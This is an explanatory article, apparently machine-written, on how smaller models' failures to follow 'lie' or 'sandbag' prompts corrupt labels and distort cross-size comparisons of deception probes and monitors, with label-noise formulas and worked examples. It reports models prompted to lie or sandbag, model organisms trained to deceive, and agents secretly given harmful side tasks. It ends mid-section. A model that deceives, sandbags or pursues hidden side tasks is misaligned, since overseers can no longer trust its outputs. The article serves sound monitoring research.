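# How Smaller Models' Failures to Follow Instructions Distort Comparisons of Probes and Monitors Across Model Sizes

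## Probes, model sizes and the sources of labels

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal numbers to predict a label, such as "deceptive" or "honest". Probes take little compute to run, and AI safety researchers hope to use them to catch models that lie to users or sabotage a task. Several studies report that probes work better on larger models. Part of that improvement may come from more accurate labels, because researchers often label a response by what the prompt told the model to do, and larger models follow instructions more often.

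An experiment by Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, shows how this could happen. They cut multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, down to two options and told models of the Qwen 2.5 family to write a short persuasive argument for one of them. An argument for the wrong option counted as deceptive. The model with 1.5 billion parameters (1.5B) often failed to produce one. Only 66.5% of its responses counted as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. Suppose a researcher labels every response to a wrong-option prompt "deceptive" without reading it. If the two percentages are the rates at which the models carried out the prompt, about a third of the small model's "deceptive" examples are mislabeled, compared with a fifth of the large model's. A detector that spots real deception equally well in both models would still score worse on the small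 one.

Boxo and colleagues instead had another model check each argument against its prompt, and they filtered out the ones that didn't follow it. Their probes still performed at chance on the 1.5B model and reached 70–80% accuracy on non-reasoning models of 7B and above, so wrong labels are not the only possible reason for probe accuracy to rise with model size.

### How a cross-size comparison works

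For every token (a word or a piece of one) each layer of a language model produces a vector of numbers, the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w the vector of weights and b a constant. Training sets w and b so that examples with the positive label (such as "deceptive") get high scores and the others get low ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses a probe of this kind that reads one layer at the last token of the prompt. On a 7B model, the probe has only 3,584 weights. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "monitor" for any trusted system that flags specific behaviours in another, usually more powerful, model. A monitor can be a probe or a second language model that reads the transcript. The subject model is the model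 being examined.

Most studies grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Wu and Wei report probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC.

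AUROC is calculated without a threshold, but a probe used as an alarm needs one. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives at a chosen threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three lies and clears both honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. With the same scores, a threshold of 0.7 catches only one lie, and balanced accuracy drops to 0.67. The two measures can differ widely in practice. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested a linear probe of an established design on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a bad behaviour. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to chance, while its AUROC was 0.75. Its scores still carried information about lying, but the threshold was in the wrong place because the team had set it on ordinary chatbot answers.

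To compare probes across model sizes, researchers collect labelled examples for each model in a series, record the activations, train a probe on some of the examples and test it on the rest. They then plot the test score against model size and fit a trend. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), a typical example, plots the AUROC of linear probes for four model families and reports that the scores rise with parameter count along a power law.

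Each model needs its own probe, because models of different sizes usually have activation vectors of different lengths, and even where the lengths match, the hundredth number in one model may not mean the same thing in another. Every point on the trend line therefore comes from a refitted probe, which is trained anew. A frozen probe, trained once and reused unchanged, works only across conditions of a single model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) found that refitting can change a score greatly even when the model's weights stay the same. Refitting also means that label errors can affect the score in two ways. Wrong labels in the training set cause the probe to learn the wrong boundary, and wrong labels in the test set cause its correct answers to be counted as errors, which pulls the measured AUROC towards 0.5.

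### Four kinds of label

Researchers can use four kinds of label. An instruction label records what the prompt told the model to do. A behaviour label comes from checking what the model did. A text-fixed label depends only on the text, so it is the same for every model that reads it. A belief label comes from comparing the model's statement with what it appears to believe.

One question is enough to distinguish them. Suppose a system prompt tells the model to answer falsely, and the user then asks whether the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true or false.

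| What the model believes and replies | Instruction label | Behaviour label | Belief label | Text-fixed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it is Canberra, replies "False" | lie | wrong answer | lie | true statement |
| Believes it is Canberra, replies "True" | lie | right answer | honest | true statement |
| Believes it is Sydney, replies "False" | lie | wrong answer | honest | true statement |
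| Believes it is Sydney, replies "True" | lie | right answer | lie | true statement |
| Replies with a jumble of both cities | lie | unclear | unclear | true statement |

The instruction label and the text-fixed label are the same in every row. This is fine for the text-fixed label, because Canberra is the capital whichever model reads the sentence, but the instruction label fully matches the model's behavior only in the top row. In the Sydney rows, a model that replies "False" has given its honest but mistaken opinion, and a check of the answer alone would count the reply as a successful lie. A model that replies "True" has said something it believes is false but that happens to be true. Hollinsworth and colleagues allow for this second case by defining a "knowing falsehood" so that it can be objectively true.

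Belief labels depend on the distinction between honesty and accuracy that Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) draw in *The MASK Benchmark*. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the facts. It lies when its statement differs from its belief and it means the listener to accept the statement. To find the belief, they ask about the same fact three times without any pressure to lie, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers conflict, they record "no belief". This takes many more queries than labelling from the prompt, and it still leaves errors. The automated pipeline agreed with the team's hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a deeper problem, which is that a prompt meant to make a model lie may change what it believes. They told Google's Gemini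 that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to talk it out of the role. They conclude that the prompt had probably altered Gemini's belief about itself, in which case answering as Qwen was not a lie.

Labels that depend only on the text avoid most of this. Wu and Wei build pairs of statements that differ only in the words that settle the label. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" is false. All 20 of their models read the same sentences with the same labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues do something similar for lies, using transcripts in which the assistant contradicts a fact stated earlier in the conversation. Because the transcript alone settles the label, they can reuse one dataset of 163,016 transcripts across models. But the labels assume that the model understands the earlier fact, and a model too weak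 to do so has no basis for recognizing the contradiction.

### How a weak model makes an instruction label wrong

The most obvious failure is to ignore the instruction. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports how accurately models judge true and false statements under neutral and deceptive prompts. Mistral 7B scored 96% on simple affirmative statements under the neutral prompt and 92% when told to deceive. If answers were labeled by the instruction, all those given under the deceptive prompt would be labeled deceptive, even though nearly all were correct.

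Other models try to follow the instruction and fail. In the same table, Gemma 2 2B fell from 96% to 49%, which is about what guessing would produce, whereas a model that lied reliably would have scored close to zero. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, told to do badly on a ten-option test, mostly chose options E and F regardless of the question. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points. A model can also partly succeed. Smith and colleagues describe Gemma 3 27B giving a wrong letter to a question about modifying a virus, then telling the user that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the project. One reading they offer is that the model could not suppress the disclaimer and that a larger one would have.

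Models also give false answers because they lack knowledge. Under neutral prompts, Gemma 2 2B correctly judged 71% of the statements from CounterFact, a set of factual claims, while Llama 3.1 70B correctly judged 89%. The small model's wrong answers are mostly mistakes rather than lies. If a study counts every answer to a truthful prompt as a true statement, its honest class will also contain such mistakes. A common remedy is to keep only the questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, as Cooney and colleagues do. This removes questions the model can't answer, but not cases where it knows the answer and ignores the instruction to lie.

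The last failure is incoherence, where the output drifts, contradicts itself or argues for both sides, so neither "lie" nor "honest" is an accurate label. Boxo and colleagues use a checker to test for one form of incoherence, in which an argument refers to options other than the assigned one.

All four failures should become rarer as models improve, though not at the same pace. The compliance rate, d, is the share of responses that carry out the instruction. When d rises with capability, fewer instruction labels are wrong. This is capability-dependent label noise, meaning that the rate of label error changes along the axis the study is plotting.

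### What a cross-size study can ask

Some studies measure how readable a concept is in a model's activations, which is how Wu and Wei describe their own subject. Text-fixed labels suit these studies best, because the texts and labels are the same for every model. A model's ignorance still affects the results, but it no longer makes the labels wrong. If a 0.5B model has never stored where Bruce Darnell served, a probe on its activations will do badly, and that is a correct finding about the model.

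A study that instead tests how well a probe detects what a model actually does needs behaviour labels, and if the behaviour is lying, it needs belief labels too. Hollinsworth and colleagues use behaviour labels to test probes on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They secretly instruct some agents to pursue a harmful side task. A judge model then marks the first step in each run that serves the side task. Everything before that step counts as negative, whereas an instruction label would have made the whole run positive because the agent had its secret instruction from the start.

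Measuring how well a monitor would do in use is harder still. It requires behaviour labels on realistic work, a threshold fixed in advance and a rough estimate of how rare the bad behaviour is. Suppose one response in a thousand is a lie, and a monitor catches every lie but raises a false alarm on 1% of honest responses. Its balanced accuracy is 99.5%, but about ten of every eleven alarms are false. Instruction labels also distort the results, because when a model is told to lie but tells the truth, a monitor that correctly raises no alarm is scored as missing a lie.

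Instruction labels correctly record which prompt the model was given, and a probe may learn to detect just that. Traces of the prompt remain in the activations whether or not the model followed it, so a probe that picks them up can score highly on instruction labels even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. Poor compliance therefore lowers a measured score only to the extent that the probe responds to the model's behavior rather than to the prompt. Boxo and colleagues list the influence of their explicit prompting among the limitations of their work.

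### Capability and parameter count

Studies also differ in what they plot on the horizontal axis. Many use the number of parameters, but Cooney and colleagues use the Intelligence Index, in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines tests of coding, science, factual recall and other skills into one score. The two measures can rank models very differently. Cooney and colleagues note that the index ranks Llama 3.3 70B below Qwen 3.5 2B, which has one thirty-fifth as many parameters. In their table, the Llama model scores 14, the same as Qwen3 4B. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives the 2B model a score of 16.

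Some of that gap comes from Llama 3.3's age, and some from the 2B model's long reasoning. Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024, and *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2024) estimated that the parameters needed for a given level of performance halve about every 3.3 months. The 2B model got its score in reasoning mode and wrote about 390 million tokens to complete the index, whereas Llama 3.3 answers directly. If a probe study has both models give a one-word answer with no reasoning, much of the small model's advantage may disappear.

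*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 obscure factual questions (the "probes" of the title) and found that accuracy tracked the logarithm of parameter count, with an R² of 0.91 across 93 open models. Newer models did not know detectably more facts than older models of the same size, although reasoning and instruction following do improve at a fixed size. This matters for labels because errors from not knowing the truth should follow parameter count, while errors from not obeying the prompt should follow capability and training. Neither parameter count nor a measure of capability therefore captures both kinds of error.

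Compliance also doesn't necessarily rise along either axis. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, the deceptive prompt lowered accuracy on affirmative statements from 97% to 10% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 98% to 60% for the 70B model. The larger model obeyed far less, so its instruction labels would be much less accurate. Whichever axis a study chooses, it has to measure d separately for each model.

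## What wrong labels do to a measured score

A short formula shows how far wrong labels pull a measured AUROC towards 0.5.

### Counting the mislabelled pairs

AUROC compares pairs of examples, so it is easiest to follow the effect one pair at a time. Suppose a researcher draws one response labelled "lie" and one labelled "honest". A share α of the "lie" class is really honest, and a share β of the "honest" class is really lies. Let A be the true AUROC, the probability that a real lie outscores a real honest answer. There are four possible pairs:

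| Response labelled "lie" | Response labelled "honest" | How often | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| lie | honest answer | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
| lie | lie | (1 − α)β | ½ |
| honest answer | honest answer | α(1 − β) | ½ |
| honest answer | lie | αβ | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives a measured AUROC of (1 − α − β)A + (α + β)/2. Subtracting ½ from both sides leaves a simpler form:

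measured AUROC − ½ = (1 − α − β)(true AUROC − ½)

The wrong labels multiply the detector's lead over chance by 1 − α − β, where α and β are the fractions of wrong labels in the two classes. If a tenth of the labels in each class are wrong, the lead shrinks by a fifth. If α + β reaches 1, every detector scores 0.5.

Balanced accuracy follows the same rule. Call the share of real lies that a detector flags its true-positive rate, or TPR, and the share of honest answers that it flags its false-positive rate, or FPR. The detector then flags (1 − α)TPR + αFPR of the "lie" class and (1 − β)FPR + βTPR of the "honest" class. Balanced accuracy is ½ plus half the difference between these two rates, and the difference works out to (1 − α − β)(TPR − FPR). So

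measured balanced accuracy − ½ = (1 − α − β)(true balanced accuracy − ½)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues proved both results in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015). They proved the balanced error result first, then derived the AUROC formula by writing AUROC as an average of balanced errors over many thresholds. They also showed that balanced error is the only weighted sum of the two error rates that behaves this way. Ordinary accuracy, for example, also depends on how common each class is.

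In the formula, α and β are contamination rates, the fraction of wrong labels within each labelled class. Much of the literature instead uses flip rates, the fraction of true members of a class that get the wrong label, and these are easy to put into the formula by mistake. Suppose 50 responses come from a "lie" prompt and 50 from a "be honest" prompt, and the model lies in 20 of the first 50 and is honest in the other 80 responses. The "lie" class has 30 wrong labels out of 50, so α is 0.60, but the flip rate for honest responses is 30/80, or 0.375. For a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95, the formula gives the correct measured value of 0.68 with the contamination rate, but 0.78 with the flip rate.

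With instruction labels, α is 1 − d under the "lie" prompt, and β is the rate at which the model lies under "be honest". If d_deceptive and d_honest are the lying rates under the two prompts, then

1 − α − β = d_deceptive − d_honest

The less the instruction changes the model's behaviour, therefore, the more the score shrinks. A model that gives false answers 30% of the time under either prompt has a scaling factor of zero.

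Jayabahu gives a related quantity, the rate at which the instruction label and the behaviour label agree:

agreement rate = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Wrong labels shrink an AUROC's distance from 0.5 by a factor of twice the agreement rate minus 1, where the agreement rate is how often the labels match the model's behavior. This formula holds when there are two instructions with equal numbers of responses, each answer is either a lie or not, and the deceptive instruction calls for a lie on every item. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, Llama 3.1 8B lied on 11.8% of the relevant trials under the honest instruction and on 68.8% under the deceptive one. The labels were therefore right 78.5% of the time, which gives a factor of 0.57. The instruction's wording mattered as much as the model. In the same game, Gemma 2 9B lied on every trial under the default deceptive instruction but on only 3.8%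 under a milder one that hinted at lying. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score 0.95 with labels from the default instruction and 0.52 with labels from the milder one.

### How a flat line becomes a trend

Take four models of increasing size and a detector whose true AUROC is 0.95 on all of them. None of the models lies under "be honest", so β is zero and the factor is simply d. The smallest model lies on 40% of the prompts that tell it to, and the others on 60%, 80% and 95%. On instruction labels, the detector scores:

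- 0.68 at d = 0.40
- 0.77 at d = 0.60
- 0.86 at d = 0.80
- 0.93 at d = 0.95

A researcher who plotted these scores against model size would see detection improve steadily, although only the labels improved.

The effect can even hide a decline in the detector's true performance. From the smallest model to the largest, d rises by a factor of almost 2.4, so the true AUROC's margin above chance could shrink by the same factor without the measured score falling. For example, the true AUROC could drop from 0.99 to 0.71 while the measured one stayed at 0.70.

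Real differences in compliance are sometimes smaller than this. Boxo and colleagues' figures for their 1.5B and 14B models are 66.5% and 79.2%. If these were the values of d, a true score of 0.95 for both models would be measured as 0.80 and 0.86. That gap is large enough to matter in a comparison of model sizes, but it couldn't account for a rise from chance to 0.9.

The bias can also run the other way, making detection seem to get worse with scale. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* reports that the deceptive prompt lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B but by only 38 for the 70B model. If every wrong answer counts as a lie, the factors are 0.87 and 0.38, and the constant 0.95 becomes 0.89 for the 8B model and 0.67 for the 70B.

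### Probes that read the instruction

All of this assumes that the detector's score depends only on whether the model lied, so a truthful answer to a "lie" prompt should score like a truthful answer to any other prompt. But a probe may instead respond to traces of the prompt in the activations.

In the extreme case, a probe gives one score to every response under a "lie" instruction and a lower score to every response under a "be honest" instruction. If the labels come from the instructions, this probe's AUROC is 1.0 for every model, however rarely the model obeys.

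Suppose the researcher now checks each response and relabels it by what the model did. With equal halves and no lying under "be honest", lies make up d/2 of all responses and honest answers make up the other (2 − d)/2. If a random lie meets an honest answer to the honest prompt, the lie always scores higher. If it meets an honest answer to the "lie" prompt, the two scores tie, which counts as half a win. The honest answer comes from the "lie" prompt with probability (1 − d)/(2 − d), so

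AUROC on behaviour labels = (1 + (1 − d)/2)/(2 − d)

That gives 0.81, 0.86, 0.92 and 0.98 for the four models. The relabelling was correct, but the scores now rise across the four models instead of staying at 1.0, even though the probe detects no lies in any of them. They rise because the instruction becomes a better predictor of what the model did as d increases.

This probe does no better than chance when it is tested only on responses to the "lie" prompt. It gives them all the same score, so every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5. Jayabahu relies on the same argument when scoring truth probes within a single condition, where any feature that only marks the condition is constant. The next table compares the instruction reader with a probe that responds only to conduct.

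| d | Conduct probe, instruction labels | Conduct probe, behaviour labels | Instruction reader, instruction labels | Instruction reader, behaviour labels | Instruction reader, within "lie" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

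The conduct probe would also keep its score of 0.95 within the "lie" prompts, so this test separates the two probes at every size. But the test needs enough lies and enough truthful responses. At d = 0.95, a researcher needs about 500 responses to the "lie" prompt to get 25 truthful ones, and a fully obedient model provides none. The test can also mislead if the model lies mostly on easy questions, because a probe that detects difficulty will then score above 0.5 without detecting lies.

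An easier check is to compare the probe's score with the agreement rate. Even a perfect detector of conduct can't score above that rate on instruction labels, because putting a true AUROC of 1 into the formula gives 1 − (α + β)/2, which is the agreement rate. For the smallest of the four models, this ceiling is 0.70. If a probe on that model scores 0.90 on instruction labels, and the gap is too big to be sampling error, the probe must be responding to something besides conduct. A score below the ceiling doesn't show whether the probe is responding only to conduct.

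Most real probes probably fall somewhere between the two extremes. With no lying under "be honest", the AUROC on instruction labels is

d × P(lie beats honest answer) + (1 − d) × P(disobedient truth beats honest answer)

where "honest answer" means a response to the honest prompt and "disobedient truth" means a truthful response to the "lie" prompt. The second probability is 0.5 for a pure conduct probe and 1 for an instruction reader. Suppose it is 0.8 and the first is 0.98. The score then rises from 0.87 to 0.97 across the four models, a much smaller trend than the conduct probe's 0.68 to 0.93. The same formula covers failed lies. If a model tries to lie and gives the right answer by mistake, its activations may resemble those of a successful lie, and the wrong label then costs the probe less than the simple formula predicts.

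### Recall and fitted power laws

Monitoring studies often report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as the share of lies a detector catches when it flags 1% of honest answers. On instruction labels, with no lying under "be honest", this becomes

measured recall = d · TPR + (1 − d) · FPR

The detector flags real lies at its true-positive rate and mislabelled truths at its false-positive rate. If it catches 80% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate on every model, its measured recall on the four models is 33%, 48%, 64% and 76%. Recall drops more than AUROC because it falls nearly in proportion to d, whereas AUROC only moves towards 0.5.

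Lies in the "honest" class cause a different problem by making the threshold too strict. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) works from the same mixture equations and shows that a threshold chosen for a given false-positive rate on contaminated data generally won't have that rate on clean data unless the negative class is clean. Suppose 2% of the "honest" responses are lies and the researcher allows the detector to flag 1% of that class. Flagging more than half of those lies would exceed the limit, so if they are typical lies, no detector can catch more than half of all lies at that threshold. A weak model that makes many mistakes can easily reach 2% if the study counts false answers as lies.

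Probe error is more sensitive still. With β at zero the formula becomes

measured error = d × true error + (1 − d)/2

At d = 0.95, the last term adds 0.025. This barely affects the measured error of a probe with a true error of 0.30, but a true error of 0.05 is measured as 0.0725, and one of 0.01 as 0.0345. Even a few wrong labels can therefore greatly shift the best probes' measured errors on the logarithmic scale that researchers use for power laws.

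In the flat example, the true error is 0.05 everywhere and the measured errors are 0.32, 0.23, 0.14 and 0.0725. Suppose the four models have 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of error and size gives

error ≈ 0.35 × N^(−0.36)

with N in billions. Each doubling of size appears to cut the error by 22%, and the fit has an R² of 0.98. That is higher than the 0.94 that Wu and Wei report for a power law across seven models whose labels come from the text. A close fit is therefore no evidence that the labels were sound. Extended to a trillion parameters, the line predicts an error of about 0.03, which is impossible here because the true error is 0.05 and wrong labels only add to it.

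Noise can also hide a real power law. If d levels off at 0.95, the measured error can't fall below 0.025 even if the true error keeps shrinking. The curve then flattens as though the probes had stopped improving.

### Errors in the training labels

The formulas so far describe errors in the labels used to grade a detector. A refitted probe also learns from labels, and random errors in those usually do less harm.

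Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains the simplest case, in which every label has the same chance of being flipped. Suppose that chance is 30%. A probe with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with the noisy labels 32% of the time, and one with a true error rate of 15% disagrees 36% of the time. The better probe still disagrees less, so training that minimises disagreement still favours it. But the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to four, so it takes more examples to tell the probes apart.

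The cost in examples is easy to see for a simple linear probe that uses the difference between the two class means as its weights. If μ₁ is the mean activation for lies and μ₀ the mean for honest answers, the noisy classes have means (1 − α)μ₁ + αμ₀ and (1 − β)μ₀ + βμ₁. The difference between them is

(1 − α − β)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Wrong labels shorten this vector by the same factor that shrinks AUROC, but don't change its direction. The random error from limited examples doesn't shrink with it, so an equally reliable direction takes about 1/d² times as many labels, where d = 1 − α − β. That is about six times as many at d = 0.40 and 1.1 times as many at d = 0.95. If a study uses 500 labels per model, the small model's probe is about as reliable as one trained on 80 clean labels, and the large model's is about as reliable as one trained on 450.

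More general results have the same form. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) proves a limit on how much worse a classifier can do on clean data when it is trained on labels with class-conditional noise, in which each class has its own fixed flip rate. Part of the limit grows with 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), where the ρs are the two flip rates, and shrinks as the number of examples rises. Menon and colleagues found a similar penalty of 1/(1 − α − β) for AUROC. These are upper limits, so the actual loss may be smaller.

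Menon and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong training labels by flipping 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones while keeping the test labels clean. AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.951 on Spambase, a dataset of emails, and from 0.991 to 0.988 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It generally fell more on smaller datasets. The same flips in the test labels would have done far more damage, cutting a true AUROC of 0.95 to 0.69 on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

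Blanchard and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they trained a classifier to tell neutrons from gamma rays, using flight-time labels that were sometimes wrong. In theory, clean and contaminated training data lead to the same best possible trade-off between true and false positives, so label errors mainly do harm when researchers measure performance. After the team corrected for errors in the test labels, the classifier was much more accurate than it had seemed. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that the same problem affects language model evaluations, where errors in the labels for correct and incorrect answers bias the AUROC of uncertainty estimation methods.

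Noisy training labels move a probe's threshold. Natarajan and colleagues show that the best classifier for noisy labels differs from the best one for clean labels only in its cut-off. In the earlier example with equal halves and d = 0.40, a probe trained on instruction labels would flag any response with more than a 20% chance of being a lie. At d = 0.95, the cut-off would be 47.5%. Each cut-off equals the share of lies in its dataset, which is where Menon and colleagues show that balanced accuracy is highest. However, anyone who used the small model's probe with its default threshold would still get extra false alarms.

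Noisy training labels may hurt probes on small models more than probes on large ones, even when both have the same number of labels. Small models' labels are wrong more often, and their probes may also need more labels. Wu and Wei's probe needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score on a 0.5B model, but only 240 on a 72B model. A few hundred labels may be plenty for the large model and far too few for the small one, even if every label is correct.

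Many of the reassuring results assume a classifier flexible enough to represent the best possible decision rule, which a linear probe may not be. Natarajan and colleagues cite a proof by Long and Servedio that a broad family of training methods based on convex potentials is poorly suited to random label noise. That proof concerns the worst case, and the Menon experiments suggest that the harm is typically modest, but they used a small neural network rather than a linear probe.

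### When the errors aren't random

Errors in instruction labels are unlikely to be spread evenly across questions. A model told to lie may do so on easy questions but fail on hard ones, so the truthful answers labelled "lie" are concentrated in the hard questions. A probe trained on these labels can learn to treat signs of difficulty as signs of lying.

If every label is equally likely to be flipped, and that chance is below one half, the noise doesn't change how examples rank by their probability of being labelled positive. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives this probability as (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ, where η is the true probability that an example is positive and ρ is the flip rate. When ρ is below one half, a higher η always gives a higher result. An uneven flip rate can change the order. Suppose 10% of the responses to hard questions are lies, and half of the honest ones are wrongly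 labelled "lie". Then 55% of the hard group has that label. If 40% of the responses to easy questions are lies and only 5% of the honest ones are mislabelled, 43% of the easy group has it. A probe trained on these labels will rank the hard group as more deceptive, although it contains far fewer lies. More labels won't help, because the probe would only learn the wrong order more precisely.

Not all uneven noise does this. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), proved that a method can still learn the correct ranking, given enough examples, for a broad class of noise that varies from item to item. The noise must preserve the order of the true probabilities, a condition the example above violates. Evidence from image classifiers is mixed. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) found that noise concentrated in certain classes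 or features could make a classifier more confident in some kinds of input than others, but that evenly spread noise did more damage to the study's task, spotting images unlike the training data. Researchers therefore need to measure, for each dataset, how far hard questions tilt a lie probe.

A more basic problem with instruction labels is that the instruction itself predicts them perfectly. Theories of random noise assume that nothing in the input reveals which labels are wrong. Here the activations may contain both a sign that the model is lying and a sign that the prompt told it to. In the four-model example, a probe that detects whether the model is lying matches 70% of the smallest model's training labels and 97.5% of the largest model's, while a probe that detects the instruction matches all of them for both models. Training therefore favours the second probe most strongly in the smallest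 model, where the two signs differ most.

Probes can find such a signal. In one of Jayabahu's controls, the responses were inserted text that stated no value, so none was a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when the test examples shared episodes with the training examples, and of 0.66–0.95 when both the episodes and the instruction wordings were new. If a small model's probe learns the instruction in this way, its score on instruction labels may be too high. A low compliance rate therefore shows that the labels are unreliable, but not whether the score is too high or too low.

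## Probe studies that take labels from instructions

Wrong instruction labels can create a trend with model size only if larger models follow instructions more often. Boxo and colleagues measured this within one model family and reported "Instruction following" figures of 66.5% for the 1.5B model and 79.2% for the 14B. If each figure covers the 400 arguments they analysed per model, the gap of 12.7 percentage points has a margin of error of about six points. Larger models did better on both plotted checks, whether the argument supported the assigned option and whether it avoided mentioning the other one. Models of every size followed the prompt less well when the assigned option was wrong, so most of the label errors in such a dataset would fall in the deceptive class.

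Larger models don't always follow instructions more reliably, as the comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B showed. Safety training may make a model less likely to lie when instructed to, even as it gets better at following other instructions.

### Prompts to underperform

Researchers also tell models to sandbag, which means doing worse on a test than they could. Here the wording of the prompt can matter more than the model's size. *Below-Chance Blindness* compares three small models on exam questions with ten options. One prompt told the model to "deliberately underperform" and to act like a much weaker model. Another told it to choose the option it thought least likely to be correct. On economics questions, the models scored as follows:

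| Model | Neutral prompt | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 mini (3.8B) | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

Random guessing scores 10%. Phi and Qwen performed almost normally when told to underperform, although the last column shows they could avoid correct answers. Llama did worse when told to, but it did not fall below chance under either prompt.

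In a probe study, the first prompt would make detection look better on Llama, and the second would make it look better on Qwen. Suppose a researcher counts every wrong answer as underperformance and has a detector that identifies wrong answers perfectly. With labels taken from the instructions, the detector would score 0.50 on Qwen with the first prompt and 0.76 with the second, on the same kind of questions. On Llama it would score 0.60 and 0.62.

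Labels can still be wrong even if a study keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly under the neutral prompt. When told to underperform, Llama 3 8B switched to a wrong answer on 35–70% of those questions, depending on the subject. Qwen 2.5 7B did so on only 7–33% and Phi on 7–35%, so most of their "underperforming" labels would be wrong. Llama and Qwen are nearly the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them.

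*Below-Chance Blindness* offers two explanations for why Phi and Qwen ignored the prompt. Their training may have made them resist hiding their abilities, or they may have been too weak to work out what the prompt wanted them to do. A failure to understand should disappear in larger, more capable models, while resistance could persist or grow.

The options always came in the same order, so Llama may have favored E and F because the wrong answers in those positions were plausible. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, tested this by rotating the options of 2,000 questions, each by a random number of places. When told to underperform, Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after it. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer landed on E and 4.3% when it landed on A. With a neutral prompt,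 its overall accuracy was 38.0%.

The preference for E was a tendency rather than a fixed rule. Llama gave the same letter before and after the rotation on only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for a strict position rule. Qwen again mostly did not follow the instruction, and its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points.

When instructed to sandbag, Llama got 78% of its answers wrong, mostly by favouring certain letters with little regard to which answer was right. A researcher who saw only the error rate might mistake this for sandbagging, and a probe trained on these responses might learn to detect only the letter preference. More capable models can do something closer to real sandbagging. Cacioli cites work by van der Weij and colleagues in which frontier models did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. If a study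 labelled both behaviours "sandbagging", its small-model and large-model probes would be detecting different things, and researchers could learn little about the effect of size from the gap between their scores.

Less is known about lies in the honest class (β in the bias formula). *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) measured deception on ordinary prompts that don't ask for deception. Among open models, the scores for deceptive behaviour and deceptive intention both tended to fall as parameter count rose, but the trend was weak (R² of 0.34 and 0.36), and newer versions of a model were sometimes more deceptive than older ones. If the trend with size holds for the neutral prompts in probe studies, small models have more wrong labels in both classes, and the bias is larger than compliance with the "lie" prompt alone would suggest.

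### *Caught in the Act*

Boxo and colleagues studied six models built on Qwen 2.5. Four were ordinary chat models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The other two were reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger model R1.

The team took questions from MMLU subjects such as philosophy, nutrition and marketing. Another model scored each question on how much it relied on factual recall and how easily someone could argue for each option, and the team removed unsuitable questions. Each of the six models then wrote arguments for both right and wrong options. The probe was a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and took the last token's activations as input.

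Probes did no better than chance in the early layers and did best about two-thirds of the way through the network. At that depth, probes on DeepSeek's 7B model passed 90%, compared with 70–80% for the ordinary 7B and 14B models and chance for the 1.5B models.

#### What the two percentages count

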